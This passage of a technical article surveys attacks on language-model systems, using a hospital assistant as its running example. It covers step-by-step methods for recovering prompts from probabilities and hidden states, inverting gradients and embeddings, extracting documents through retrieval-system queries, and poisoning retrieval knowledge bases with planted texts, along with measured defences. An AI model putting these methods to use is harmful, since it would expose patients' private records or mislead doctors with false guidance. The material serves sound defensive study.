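| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 50,257 | 99.7% | 92.2% | 32.9% | 0.3% | 60.8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 3 billion | 151,936 | 93.8% | 42.4% | 2.9% | 0.0% | 32.7% |

Natural text was easier to recover than random tokens. On TinyStories, the software recovered 87.6% of snippets from Reddit comments and 95.7% of snippets from children's stories like those in the model's training data. The longest input it recovered, with repeated attempts, had 17 tokens. When it had only 25 tokens of output text and no probabilities, it recovered just 3.6% of the random inputs. That test also assumed greedy decoding, which deployed chatbots seldom use.

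The researchers also tried 5,000 synthetic chatbot messages of 15 to 24 tokens that contained personal details. They recovered none of the messages exactly, but found 139 of the private tokens, less than 1% of the total, including parts of passwords and identity card numbers. This is of little use to an attacker interested in one patient, but could still matter to one with a large collection of logged outputs. The attacker also has to guess the length of the prompt, and cannot tell from a failed search whether the guess was wrong or the search missed the answer.

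### Exact recovery from internal states

Before it produces probabilities, a model computes an internal state for each token at each layer. Each state is a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. Researchers often assumed that this computation loses information, so that different prompts could end up with the same state. In *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that for standard models that generate text, the map from prompts to states is "almost surely" injective, meaning that, with probability one, different prompts give different states.

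The proof takes two different prompts, s and s′, and considers the squared distance between their final states as a function of the model's weights θ:

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

Here r is the state at the last token. The operations inside the model are smooth enough to make h a real-analytic function, and such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, as a curve has no area. The researchers construct one setting of the weights for which the two states differ, so h is not zero everywhere. Training starts from random weights, which have zero chance of falling in a set without volume. The researchers show that this chance is still zero after any finite number of ordinary training steps.

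The proof assumes exact arithmetic and gives no minimum distance between two states, so rounding in a computer could still make them identical. The researchers therefore compared the final states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, in several models and found no matches. Storing the weights in a compressed, rounded form produced none either. Someone could still deliberately build a model in which different prompts produce the same state, for example by giving two tokens identical embeddings.

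The result concerns the prompt and does not show that the weights contain the training data. In 2024 the Hamburg data protection commissioner argued that a model's weights are not personal data. Nikolaou and colleagues point out that this argument does not cover the internal states a model computes from a user's text.

Recovering the prompt exploits the fact that these models read from left to right, so the state at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point. An attacker can therefore solve one token at a time. The researchers' algorithm, SIPIT, works as follows:

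1. Take the observed state at the first position and run candidate tokens through the model until one reproduces it.
2. Keep that token, move to the second position and try candidates after the known first token.
3. Continue until the last position, using gradients to try the most promising tokens first.

SIPIT needs at most about a million trials to recover a 20-token prompt from GPT-2, which has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, although there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of that length. In a test on 100 such prompts, it recovered every token, taking an average of 28 seconds per prompt. It also recovered all 50 ten-token prompts from a compressed version of the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 model, in about nine minutes each.

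To recover a prompt with SIPIT, an attacker needs the state at every position in some layer and the model's weights to test the candidates, so chat access alone is not enough. The proof implies that the last state alone identifies the prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues give no efficient way to recover the prompt from it.

Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, studied which tokens such attacks get wrong. Their method searches for numbers that reproduce the observed state and chooses a real token only at the end. On ten-token prompts and the smallest GPT-2, exact recovery rose from 66.9% to 97.5% when they doubled the search steps and checked more candidate tokens. In a direct comparison, SIPIT achieved 100% recovery at 0.65 seconds per token, while their method achieved 96% at about 31 seconds per token.

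The errors were mostly in common words such as "the", "and" and "of", whose embeddings lie close together. Names, technical terms and digits were easier to recover, so a flawed reconstruction of Mrs Adler's letter could lose an "and" but keep "warfarin" and the dose. The attacker can also check a reconstruction without seeing the original, because a wrong token produces states that clearly differ from the observed ones.

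### Text from shared gradients

When several hospitals train a model by federated learning, a server sends each one the current weights and combines the gradients they compute from their own letters. A hospital could poison the training, but the server can also attack just by reading the gradients it receives.

Some gradients directly reveal which words were in the training text. A language model has a row of numbers, called an embedding, for each token in its vocabulary, and training on a letter changes only the rows for tokens in that letter. If the gradient for "warfarin" is not zero, the word was in that batch of letters. Hospitals can prevent this by freezing the embeddings, which means not updating them during training.

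The gradients for the other layers still depend on the text. In gradient inversion, the attacker makes up a text, computes the gradients it would produce and adjusts it until they match the ones the hospital sent. With x′ as the made-up text and g as the observed gradient, the attacker tries to minimise

‖∇L(x′) − g‖²

where L is the training penalty. Unlike the search for a typical class member, this search is tied to the particular letters in the batch. But an attacker often recovers many of the right tokens in the wrong order, because a token's identity affects the gradients much more than its position does.

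Earlier attacks on language models also depended on convenient settings. Most assumed that the embeddings were trainable and that the attacker knew the exact text lengths, and they switched off dropout, a common training technique that disables a random part of the network at each step. With dropout on, the attacker doesn't know which parts were disabled, so even the correct text may produce gradients that don't match.

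*Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* (Feng, Ma et al., 2024) presents GRAB, an attack designed for these conditions. GRAB estimates the disabled parts along with the text. It then tries different token orders, and it adds or removes blank filler tokens so that it doesn't need to know the text's length.

Feng and colleagues tested GRAB on BERT and RoBERTa, models that classify text rather than write it. In the easier benchmark settings, GRAB recovered up to 92.9% of the private text, up to 28.9 percentage points more than the best earlier attack. With frozen embeddings and dropout, its lead was up to 48.5 points. It remained effective with batches of up to 128 texts, and when the clients pruned their gradients or added noise to them. These results don't directly show what would happen with a hospital assistant that writes text. Feng and colleagues consider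 text-writing models easier to attack, because the model's next-token probabilities help to put the recovered words in order.

### Which deployments expose these numbers

| Signal | Where an attacker might get it | What else the attack needs | Main protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token probabilities | An API that returns them, traffic between the model and another program, or logs | An inverter trained on similar prompts, or the weights | Return text only and delete probability logs |
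| Internal states at every position | A leaked cache, a shared server, or a model split between two machines | The same weights | Encryption, strict access and short retention |
| Gradients | The coordinating server in federated learning, or an intercepted update | The weights that the participants share | Secure aggregation and noise |

Embeddings in a vector database usually compress a whole chunk into a single list of numbers, so attackers need other methods to recover its text.

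Withholding probabilities is an effective defence, but returning only the top few can be safe for one-word answers and unsafe for longer ones. In tests on TinyStories with inputs of one to three tokens, Skapars and colleagues recovered 99.9% of the inputs from all the probabilities for one output token, and 19.5% from only the top five. With the top five for each of 25 output tokens, they recovered 85.7%. With 100 tokens of output text and no probabilities, they recovered 16.7%.

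Rounding is a less drastic option for services that have to return some scores. In the 2015 experiments it made the face attack much less effective with almost no effect on the service, although the researchers had not tested whether attackers could adapt. Coarse rounding could plausibly help protect language-model prompts too, because it would erase the very small probabilities of unlikely tokens, which probably carry many of the traces of a rare word in the prompt. However, the language-model studies above tested returning fewer probabilities, not rounding them.

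The hospital should also protect stored probabilities. If it deletes prompts after a day but keeps the probabilities for quality monitoring, part of the prompts may still be recoverable from them. Skapars and colleagues advise companies to cover the storage and transmission of these probabilities explicitly in their user agreements.

Internal states need the same protection as the text itself, as both Nikolaou and colleagues and Słowikowski and Majewski conclude. Chat services commonly cache numbers computed from earlier tokens to avoid repeating work, and Nikolaou and colleagues name a leaked cache as a natural setting for their attack. There is also a risk when the hospital runs the first layers on its own computers and sends the states to a supplier for the remaining layers. Encryption protects these states from an eavesdropper but not from the supplier, which has to decrypt them to finish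 the computation. Adding a little noise to the states does not help, since SIPIT still works if the noise is less than half the smallest distance between the states of competing tokens. More noise might stop it but would also make the model's answers worse.

Secure aggregation prevents the server from seeing any single hospital's gradient update. In a simple version, each pair of hospitals agrees on secret random numbers, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Each update then looks random, but the random numbers cancel when the server sums the updates. The server can still try to invert the total, which resembles a gradient from a larger batch. GRAB's results on batches of 128 suggest that secure aggregation may not be enough without differentially private noise.

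Secure aggregation can also make poisoning harder to detect. In the experiments on federated learning, the only check that reliably excluded a poisoning hospital compares individual updates, which secure aggregation hides from the server. Hospitals that train a model together therefore have to weigh the risk of a dishonest server against the risk of a dishonest partner.

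## Recovering documents from a retrieval system's vectors and answers

A thief who copies the hospital's vector database gets only embeddings and has to turn them back into text. A user with an ordinary login can get much of the database's content from the assistant's answers by asking enough questions, because the assistant searches the database to answer them.

### Why an embedding is not anonymous

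Organisations often guard embeddings less carefully than documents. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, describe a common assumption that an embedding keeps the meaning of a text but makes its wording impossible to recover. A company that believes this might keep only the embeddings to comply with a rule on minimising personal data, or send them to an outside host that never receives the documents.

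Arithmetic makes this assumption doubtful. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6 bits, so a 20-token sentence takes at most about 330 bits. An embedding of 1,536 numbers with 32 bits each holds about 49,000 bits, roughly 150 times as much. Even if the software kept only the sign of each number, the embedding would hold 1,536 bits, which is still more than the sentence needs.

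A vector can have room to encode a sentence without encoding it. An embedding model could in principle give every sentence about warfarin the same vector, but then a doctor's search for a letter about a 5 mg dose could not distinguish it from one about a 3 mg dose. Embeddings that are useful for search must keep texts apart, which leaves small differences that an attacker can try to read.

### How vec2text rebuilds a text

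The best-known attack, vec2text, comes from Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*. It looks for the text x whose embedding is closest to the stolen embedding e:

x̂ = arg max cos(φ(x), e)

where φ is the embedding model. Since nobody can try every possible text, vec2text makes a guess and corrects it:

1. The attacker embeds millions of public texts with the same embedding model. At OpenAI's 2023 prices, five million passages of 70 tokens cost $35.
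2. The attacker trains one language model, the inverter, to write a text when given its embedding.
3. The inverter receives the stolen embedding and writes a first guess.
4. The attacker embeds this guess and compares the result with the stolen embedding.
5. A second trained model, the corrector, receives both embeddings, the difference between them and the words of the guess. It writes a new version.
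6. The attacker repeats steps 4 and 5, keeping a new version only if its embedding is closer to the stolen one.

The attacker can check a guess without having the original text, because two different texts almost never have the same embedding. If the guess's embedding has a similarity of exactly 1 to the original's, the guess is almost certainly right.

Morris and colleagues tested this on 32-token Wikipedia passages embedded with GTR-base, an open model. The first guess was never exactly right. Fifty rounds of correction recovered 40.6% of the passages word for word, and following several candidate texts in parallel raised this to 92.0%. Against OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, the full method recovered 60.9% of texts of about 32 tokens but only 8.0% of texts of about 81 tokens. Reconstructions of the longer texts still had most of the right words, with a word-overlap score of 84 out of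 100.

They also attacked clinical notes from MIMIC-III, a hospital records database in which other researchers had replaced patients' names with invented ones. They cut each note to 32 tokens and used only notes containing a name. The attack recovered 89% of the full names and 26% of the notes exactly, although the models had trained on Wikipedia. In one note, it changed the invented surname Arntson to Arpson but kept the fact that an infant was still on a breathing tube. It was least accurate on detailed medical terms such as "hypoxic".

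Chunk length therefore matters a lot for the hospital. An attacker would probably recover a whole page of a discharge letter only with errors, but could recover an allergy entry or an appointment note in full. Doctors' questions are also short, so a log of question embeddings deserves as much protection as the letters.

### The 2026 test on commercial embedding models

Elaasar and Lopes adapted vec2text to two newer commercial models, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed, and kept GTR-base for comparison. They used texts of 60 to 80 characters, about as long as a typical question to a chatbot, with 800 texts in each of five categories. The table gives the share recovered exactly, ignoring capital letters and surrounding spaces:

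| Text | GTR-base | mistral-embed | text-embedding-3-small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 14.8% | 31.6% | 47.4% |
| General instructions | 11.1% | 18.5% | 24.5% |
| Paraphrased general instructions | 8.1% | 12.6% | 19.8% |
| Wikipedia passages | 9.0% | 9.9% | 14.4% |
| Short code snippets | 6.0% | 7.0% | 9.8% |

The health-related texts in the first row were prompts that people had written for chatbots, not medical records. The researchers selected them by keywords such as "symptom" and "hospital". Many of the prompts begin with a stock phrase like "What are the symptoms of", which may be why the attack recovered so many of them. Elaasar and Lopes warn against applying the figure to clinical notes, and they did not measure how often the attack recovered names, numbers or other sensitive details.

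The researchers also did not run the attack without the stolen embedding or with the wrong one, so part of the 47.4% could come from what the inverter had learned in general about how people phrase such questions. The results come from a single training run, so small differences between the models may be due to chance. The researchers do not claim that one company's embeddings are generally less safe than another's.

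Other limits make the attack look weaker than it could be. The researchers allowed at most five corrections and did not follow several candidates in parallel. On GTR-base, the 2023 attack recovered 92% of Wikipedia passages, compared with 9% here. The two tests also differed in their training data and passage length, but the size of the gap suggests that an attacker who made more corrections and followed more candidates would recover more. The test is good evidence that newer commercial embeddings can still be inverted, but it does not give a reliable estimate of how much of a hospital's database a thief could read.

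### Attacks that need less access

Vec2text needs millions of pairs of text and embedding, and new training for every embedding model. *ALGEN* (Chen, Xu and Bjerva, 2025) reduces this to a few leaked pairs. Before stealing anything, the attacker can choose their own embedding model and train a text generator on 150,000 public texts to turn that model's embeddings into text.

The stolen embeddings come from a different model, so their numbers mean something else, and the attacker has to translate them. Let E_V be the leaked embeddings, one per row, and let E_A be the embeddings that the attacker's own model gives for the same texts. The attacker looks for a matrix W that makes E_V W as close as possible to E_A, and ordinary least squares gives the answer in one step:

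W = (E_Vᵀ E_V)⁻¹ E_Vᵀ E_A

Multiplying any other stolen embedding by W gives a vector that the generator can turn into text.

Chen and colleagues measured the results with Rouge-L, a score from 0 to 100 based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order. With 1,000 leaked pairs, ALGEN scored between 38 and 46 on six embedding models, including 41 on two from OpenAI, while Vec2text scored at most 17. With 30 pairs, ALGEN scored above 20. They also call the attack partly successful with a single leaked pair, but this is generous, since one pair gives a score of about 10 and random vectors score 7. Even on embeddings from the attacker's own model, the generator reached only 54, so a better generator could make the attack stronger.

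*Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026) lists ALGEN as needing leaked embeddings but not their texts. But the attacker cannot calculate E_A without the texts, so they need some texts paired with their embeddings. A former employee might have kept some of the hospital's letters, and anyone who can use the same embedding service can make pairs by embedding their own texts.

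Other attacks need only the stolen embedding and the ability to query the model that produced it. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) presents ZSinvert, which uses a general-purpose language model to propose texts and keeps those whose embeddings are closest to the target. ZSinvert does not require training a new model for each embedding model. It recovers a text's key meaning, but not necessarily its exact words.

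Zero2Text, which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2026, combines this approach with ALGEN's translation. As Raelijohn and colleagues describe it, a language model proposes sentences and the attacker sends some of them to the victim's embedding model. Each reply gives the attacker another text-embedding pair, which improves a linear map between the attacker's own embedding space and the victim's. The attacker can use this map to score further sentences and needs no leaked pairs to start.

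According to Raelijohn and colleagues, all these attacks require either access to the embedding model or some leaked pairs. Hiding the model's name is weak protection, since they show that an outsider can sometimes identify a search system's model by sending it unusual queries and comparing the documents it returns with those each candidate model would return. This requires a public document collection, so it would not work directly on private letters. But if a hospital uses a popular open embedding model, a thief can download the same model and query it without limit.

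### What protects the vectors, and the cost to search

Adding random noise to each embedding is the simplest defence. Morris and colleagues found that a small amount of noise cut the reconstruction score to 13% of its original value and reduced search quality by about 2%, but more noise badly damaged search. They tested this defence only against their own attack.

Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases*, tested the same amount of noise on ten public search collections, again against vec2text. They compared it with their own defence, in which a language model writes ten questions that each document could answer, and the database stores the embeddings of these questions instead of the document's embedding. The averages over the ten collections, on scales from 0 to 1, are:

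| What the database stores | Single-word overlap with the original | Phrase overlap with the original | Search quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary embeddings | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.431 |
| Embeddings with noise | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.429 |
| Embeddings of generated questions | 0.27 | 0.02 | 0.415 |

Noise had almost no effect on search quality as measured by NDCG, which is higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the results. The reconstructions still shared many single words with the originals, and one of those words could be a diagnosis, so measuring only whole phrases overstates how well noise works as a defence. Chen and colleagues examined several established defences against ALGEN and found none effective.

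The generated questions leaked less, but search quality fell noticeably on some collections and the database must hold ten times as many vectors. An attacker who knew about the defence and combined several questions for each document raised the single-word overlap to 0.34 on average. The test used documents of only 32 tokens and measured shared words rather than leaked facts. A generated question such as "Why does Mrs Adler take warfarin?" would leak her name and her medicine even if the letter stayed hidden.

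Secret transformations keep search quality almost intact, which is also why they are weak defenses. One proposal multiplies all embeddings by a secret number, but Feng and colleagues point out that an attacker can undo this by rescaling every vector to length 1. Applying a secret rotation to all the vectors would be harder to undo and would leave every distance, and so every search result, unchanged. But a rotation is a linear map, which is what ALGEN's least-squares step estimates, so an attacker with enough leaked pairs of text and transformed vector could learn the secret along with the translation.

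Ordinary encryption protects the vectors if a disk or backup is stolen, and it doesn't change the search results. As with internal states, though, it doesn't protect them from a host that has to decrypt them, or from someone with a working database password. Researchers have also proposed schemes that search encrypted or isolated data. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which reviews 135 studies, finds that such schemes commonly make the system slower, less useful or worse at finding documents.

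Access control does not reduce search quality. Morris et al. and Elaasar and Lopes both conclude that embeddings need the same protection as the text behind them. For the hospital, this means the vectors need the same reading restrictions, contract terms for outside hosts and deletion dates as the text. If the hospital deletes Mrs Adler's letter from the archive but keeps its embedding in the database, it has not fully deleted the letter.

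### Extraction through ordinary questions

These protections don't cover the assistant's answers, because the assistant reads the original text of each chunk it retrieves. In query-only extraction, a user asks many questions and collects the pieces of the knowledge base that appear in the replies. In *External Data Extraction Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, He, Chen and colleagues (2025) assume an ordinary user who can type anything and read the reply, but does not know which model the system uses or which documents it holds.

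Two conditions must hold before a new document leaks. The retrieval condition is that the search returns a document the attacker has not seen yet. The generation condition is that the model then reveals the document's content in its answer. He and colleagues require a nearly word-for-word copy, but for patient data a paraphrase that gives the diagnosis should count too. If Rₜ is the set of documents retrieved for question t and Aₜ is the answer, the number of documents leaked after T questions is

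|{d : d ∈ Rₜ and Aₜ reveals d, for some t ≤ T}|

The number of documents the search returns per question limits how many an attacker can reach. If it returns four, 200 questions can reach at most 800 documents. The real number will be lower because similar questions return the same documents, so an attacker has to spread the questions over many topics.

He and colleagues tested their attack on systems built on four models, with knowledge bases of Enron emails and medical conversations. It extracted 35% of the data from a system that used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while the earlier attacks they compared it with extracted nothing. A simple instruction not to disclose documents often stopped the earlier attacks completely. But the new attack automatically searches for wording that the model will accept, and it worked on all 16 systems they tested.

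### How much a benchmark recovered, and what the defences did

Qi, Sahu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, ran six attacks against four defences on English collections of medical conversations, company emails, a novel and an encyclopaedia of Pokémon. They measured the two conditions separately. The table shows their retrieval score, averaged over the four collections, with and without a rule that discards documents too dissimilar to the question:

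| How the attacker chooses questions | No defence | Similarity threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Computer-optimised to reach unexplored parts of the knowledge base | 60.9% | 24.0% |
| Computer-optimised to resemble random sentences from Wikipedia | 56.9% | 28.7% |
| Built partly on text already extracted | 26.5% | 22.4% |
| Ordinary-looking questions on relevant topics | 24.5% | 31.3% |
| Random strings of tokens | 20.3% | 11.2% |
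| Random sentences | 11.7% | 6.0% |

These percentages give the number of different documents retrieved divided by the total number the system returned, including repeats, so they are not shares of the knowledge base. Qi and colleagues compared the cost of the attacks over 200 questions each. If each question returned four documents, a score of 60.9% would mean about 487 different documents, which is nearly half of a collection of 1,000 but less than 0.5% of a collection of 100,000. The ordinary-looking questions scored higher with the threshold than without it, probably because the threshold removes weak matches and so reduces the total that the score divides by.

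A strict threshold stopped almost all retrieval by nearly every attack, but it also made the system miss many documents that honest users needed. He and colleagues likewise found that thresholds help only partly and make the system less useful.

The other three defences act on the question or the answer. A language model that screened questions for signs of extraction blocked most attacks, and instructing the answering model not to reveal private text also reduced leakage. Neither worked well against the ordinary-looking questions, which do not ask the model to copy text. Telling the model to summarise the documents instead of quoting them greatly reduced copying. On a Vietnamese medical collection, it cut the word-overlap score of the strongest retrieval attack from 99 to 13 out of 100.

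Summarising documents hides their wording better than it hides their facts. Even without a defence, answers to the ordinary-looking questions scored almost zero for word overlap with the Chinese and Vietnamese medical collections, because the answers were already paraphrases. Qi and colleagues reasonably treat this as a weaker attack, since each answer reveals less. But, as with memorised text, a paraphrase that reveals Mrs Adler's medicine is still a leak.

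An attacker who gets a paraphrase also has to work out which parts came from the private documents and which from the model's general knowledge. In *Fine-Grained Privacy Extraction from Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems via Knowledge Asymmetry Exploitation*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) do this by asking a standard model without access to the documents the same question. Sentences that appear only in the retrieval system's answer probably come from its knowledge base. The researchers report a success rate of over 91% for knowledge bases covering one subject and 83% for those covering several. These rates measure how well the method finds private sentences in the answers, not how much of the knowledge base it recovered.

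How the hospital stores its documents also affects how much an attacker can extract. When Qi and colleagues converted documents into short statements linking two things, such as "Adler – takes – warfarin", attackers extracted more sensitive information per token than from ordinary text. They extracted the least from documents cut into fixed-length, overlapping chunks. A format that makes search more precise can therefore also make extraction more efficient.

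A more basic problem with defences that check one question at a time is that a patient attacker's questions may each look harmless. Xu and colleagues found that only two of 56 proposed defences for retrieval systems address attacks that build up over many queries or aim at queries unknown in advance. One replaces the knowledge base with a synthetic version that has a fixed differential-privacy budget. The other tracks what a series of answers has revealed. Xu and colleagues also warn that studies report leakage in incompatible units, so nobody can use the published percentages to rank the defences.

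### Retrieval that respects each user's permissions

Permission-aware retrieval passes the model only documents that the user could open directly. Each chunk keeps the access list of the document it came from. The software takes the user's identity from the login, not from anything typed in the question, and the search ignores every chunk the user is not allowed to read.

Access restrictions in the archive prevent leaks at the retrieval step. If the archive limits Mrs Adler's letter to her ward, the letter will never enter the prompt, however a dermatologist on another ward phrases the question. The model cannot repeat a letter it has not received, so the protection does not depend on the model refusing a request. An instruction such as "do not reveal letters from other wards" is much weaker, because the letter is already in the model's input.

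Permissions also limit what an attacker can extract. If the archive holds 40,000 letters and a doctor may open 600 of them, the doctor could extract at most those 600, or 1.5% of the archive, even with unlimited questions. The assistant still makes it easier to collect those letters in bulk, and an administrator who can open everything could still extract everything. The same permissions help against planted documents that instruct the assistant to disclose records, because the assistant can retrieve only what the current user may see.

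If the system picks the five closest chunks and only then removes the forbidden ones, the doctor may get no answer even though the sixth chunk was permitted and useful. An unexpectedly empty result could also suggest that a restricted document on the subject exists. Restricting the search itself to permitted chunks is safer. Xu and colleagues describe one system that builds detailed access rules into retrieval, and another, for knowledge bases stored as networks of linked facts, that checks permission at every link. Checking every link is necessary because a letter the doctor is allowed to read can lead to a record the doctor is not allowed to read.

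Permissions can also get lost between the archive and the assistant. The assistant often connects through a single service account that can read everything, so it has to apply each user's restrictions itself. If the index copies the access lists only once a week, a doctor who changes wards can still see letters from the old ward for up to a week. Saved answers and summaries need access lists too, and a summary of several letters should be open only to people who may read all of them.

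Permission-aware retrieval does much less against embedding inversion. If the database itself enforces the permissions, a doctor's stolen login gives access only to the vectors that doctor is allowed to see. But a thief with a full copy of the database can ignore the permissions, and the access labels may show which vectors belong to the psychiatric ward. The hospital can reduce this risk by giving each of its most sensitive departments its own store and encryption key, so that stealing one store and its key does not expose the rest.

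## How RAG poisoning changes a system's answers

Permission-aware retrieval controls which documents reach the model, but it doesn't check whether they are true. If an attacker gets a false dosage guideline into a folder that every doctor may read, the guideline passes the permission check just as a genuine one would. The attacker does not have to alter the model, the software or the doctor's question.

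### The two conditions

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) derives two conditions that a planted text must meet. The search must return the text for the attacker's chosen question (the retrieval condition), and the model must give the attacker's answer when it reads the text (the generation condition). Zou and colleagues wrote texts that would produce the false answer as the model's only context, and expected them to work among other passages too. The generation condition is harder to meet in a real system, because the model has to follow the planted text over the true documents beside it and what it learned in training.

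The conditions can conflict. A text that merely repeated the question would closely match it in the search but contain no answer. Zou and colleagues therefore build each planted text from two parts, one that gets it retrieved and one that supports the false answer.

Suppose a doctor asks "Can a patient on warfarin take ibuprofen?" and the software retrieves the five closest chunks. The correct advice is to avoid the combination because it raises the risk of bleeding, and the attacker wants the assistant to say it is safe. With invented similarity scores, the search might rank the documents like this:

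| Document | Similarity | Rank before the attack | Rank with planted text A only | Rank with all five planted texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted text A | 0.92 | – | 1 | 1 |
| Planted text B | 0.90 | – | – | 2 |
| Pharmacy interaction list | 0.88 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Planted text C | 0.87 | – | – | 4 |
| Planted text D | 0.86 | – | – | 5 |
| Pain-relief guideline | 0.85 | 2 | 3 | not retrieved |
| Planted text E | 0.84 | – | – | not retrieved |
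| Warfarin clinic protocol | 0.81 | 3 | 4 | not retrieved |
| Leaflet on bleeding risks | 0.79 | 4 | 5 | not retrieved |
| Old discharge letter | 0.76 | 5 | not retrieved | not retrieved |

One planted text displaces only the old letter from the retrieved results, so the model still receives four true documents. Five planted texts displace the guideline, the protocol, the leaflet and the letter, leaving only the interaction list to contradict the attacker's claim. The displaced documents remain unchanged in the knowledge base, so a doctor who opened the guideline directly would find nothing wrong with it.

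The planted texts score so well because the attacker wrote them for this one question, while the guideline covers many drugs and its embedding reflects all of them. Some systems also rank documents by the dot product, q · d, without dividing it by the lengths of the two vectors as cosine similarity does. This lets an attacker raise the score by increasing the length of the document's vector as well as by changing its direction. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) found in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that dot-product search is particularly vulnerable for this reason. Several of the experiments below used dot-product search, which probably helped the attackers a little.

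The generation condition is hard to defeat because a useful system also has to follow retrieved documents when they contradict the model's training. If the hospital changes a dose limit, the assistant should follow the new guideline even though the model learned the old limit. A model that always trusted its training over the documents would resist many planted texts, but connecting it to a knowledge base would be of little use.

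### Five planted texts per question

Zou and colleagues tested PoisonedRAG on eight language models, using questions from three public collections. In the best-known result, they added five texts per target question to a knowledge base of 2,681,468 Wikipedia passages, and the system gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the questions. They summarise the attack success rate as about 90%. The five texts make up about 0.0002% of the knowledge base, but its size hardly matters because a planted text competes only with the few passages that are close to the same question.

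The attacker needs to know the question and be able to add texts to the knowledge base, but does not need to read the knowledge base or query the language model. In the black-box version, the attacker cannot query the embedding model either. In the white-box version, they know its weights, which is realistic when a system uses a public model. Zou and colleagues mention insiders, fake news sites and Wikipedia as ways to add texts. An earlier study conservatively estimated that someone could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia articles.

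*Architecture Matters* (Korn, 2026) raises a good objection to this set-up. If an attacker plants five texts and the system retrieves five, the model may read only the attacker's texts. The experiment then shows that a model relies on its documents when they all agree, which is what its owner wants. It is weaker evidence of how a model handles one false document among several true ones.

The result also depends on the test. In a benchmark by Zhang, Xin and colleagues, the black-box attack succeeded on 62% of the same kind of questions, and on 65% to 91% in four other collections. The search found the planted texts almost perfectly (0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1), so most of the failures came from the generation condition. Scoring may explain part of the gap from the original study's 97%, because the benchmark used a language model to judge the answers, while the original study counted any answer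 that contained the attacker's wording.

### One planted document

Later attacks plant only one text per question, which is closer to what someone with access to a single wiki page could do. They also assume the attacker knows the correct answer, and differ mainly in how the planted text counters it. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) introduced CorruptRAG, which presents the correct answer as out of date. According to Korn, its inventors reported success rates of 95% and 97% for a version in fluent prose and one built from a template. AuthChain, which Chang and colleagues published in 2025, backs the false answer with invented experts or institutions.

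Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026), in *DenialRAG*, tried something that earlier attackers had mostly avoided. Their planted text names the correct answer and explains it away as a mistake. It has at most 100 words, and the attacker knows nothing about the search, the model or the other documents. The researchers compared it with four other single-document attacks on eight models. They used 100 questions from each of three collections, all of which the system had answered correctly before the attack. The averages over the three collections were:

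| What the planted text does | Four cheaper models | Four "frontier" models |
|---|---|---|
| Simply states the false answer (PoisonedRAG with one text) | 54.7% | 42.8% |
| Cites invented authorities (AuthChain) | 73.9% | 49.3% |
| Pushes the false answer directly, like an instruction | 77.8% | 57.8% |
| Calls the correct answer outdated (CorruptRAG) | 76.5% | 64.7% |
| Names the correct answer and denies it (DenialRAG) | 83.5% | 53.2% |

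The "frontier" group includes GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so not every model in it is at the frontier. Every attack was less effective on this group, but DenialRAG's success rate fell by 30 points and CorruptRAG's by only 12. On GPT-5.5, the newest OpenAI model in the test, CorruptRAG still succeeded on 69% to 91% of the questions and DenialRAG on 31% to 44%.

Zhurekbay and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. A capable model can compare a flat contradiction with what it learned in training, but it cannot tell from memory whether something has changed since. This is a concern for hospitals, where notices withdrawing older advice are routine.

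Newer models were not always safer. DenialRAG's average success rate was 52.3% on GPT-4o, 69.3% on GPT-5.2 and 39.7% on GPT-5.5. The instruction-like text succeeded on 91% to 99% of the questions on GPT-5.2. Korn reports that in Zhang, Xin and colleagues' benchmark, systems built on Anthropic's Claude models were markedly more resistant than others. But a hospital that picks a model for its resistance would have to retest after every upgrade.

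The DenialRAG study counts an attack as successful even if the response mentions the false answer only to reject it. Korn used a stricter rule that also required the response to omit the correct answer. On GPT-5-mini and the same collection of questions, he measured a success rate of 81.9% for CorruptRAG, against 83% in the DenialRAG study, so the crude scoring does not seem to have inflated that figure much.

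### Split documents, reworded questions and more true documents

In most of these experiments, researchers plant a short text that the system stores whole, then ask the exact question the text was written to answer. Real systems cut documents into chunks, and a cut can separate the part of a planted paragraph that matches the question from the part that gives the false answer. Doctors also phrase questions in their own way, which may not match the wording the attacker prepared for.

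Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Confundo*, tested attacks under both conditions. They hid planted texts in longer documents, split these into chunks of 128 tokens and gave the model the three chunks closest to the question. They chose this chunk size and number because the combination gave the most accurate answers without an attack. The best of four earlier attacks, AuthChain, succeeded on 54% of questions about the Harry Potter books when the questions had the expected wording. Rewording the questions cut the earlier attacks' success by a further 40–50%, and Hu and colleagues say that even slight rephrasing can halve it.

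Attackers can adapt to splitting and rewording. Hu and colleagues trained a small language model to write planted texts that survive both, and these succeeded on 88% of the Harry Potter questions. Rewording lowered their success rate by only 7%. The texts averaged about 31 words, compared with 115 for AuthChain. The system under attack used one of the three embedding models that the researchers had trained against, which favours their method. However, the search also returned almost all of their texts with three retrieval methods they had not trained against. On news questions that the small model had not seen in training, the success rate fell from 83% to 74%.

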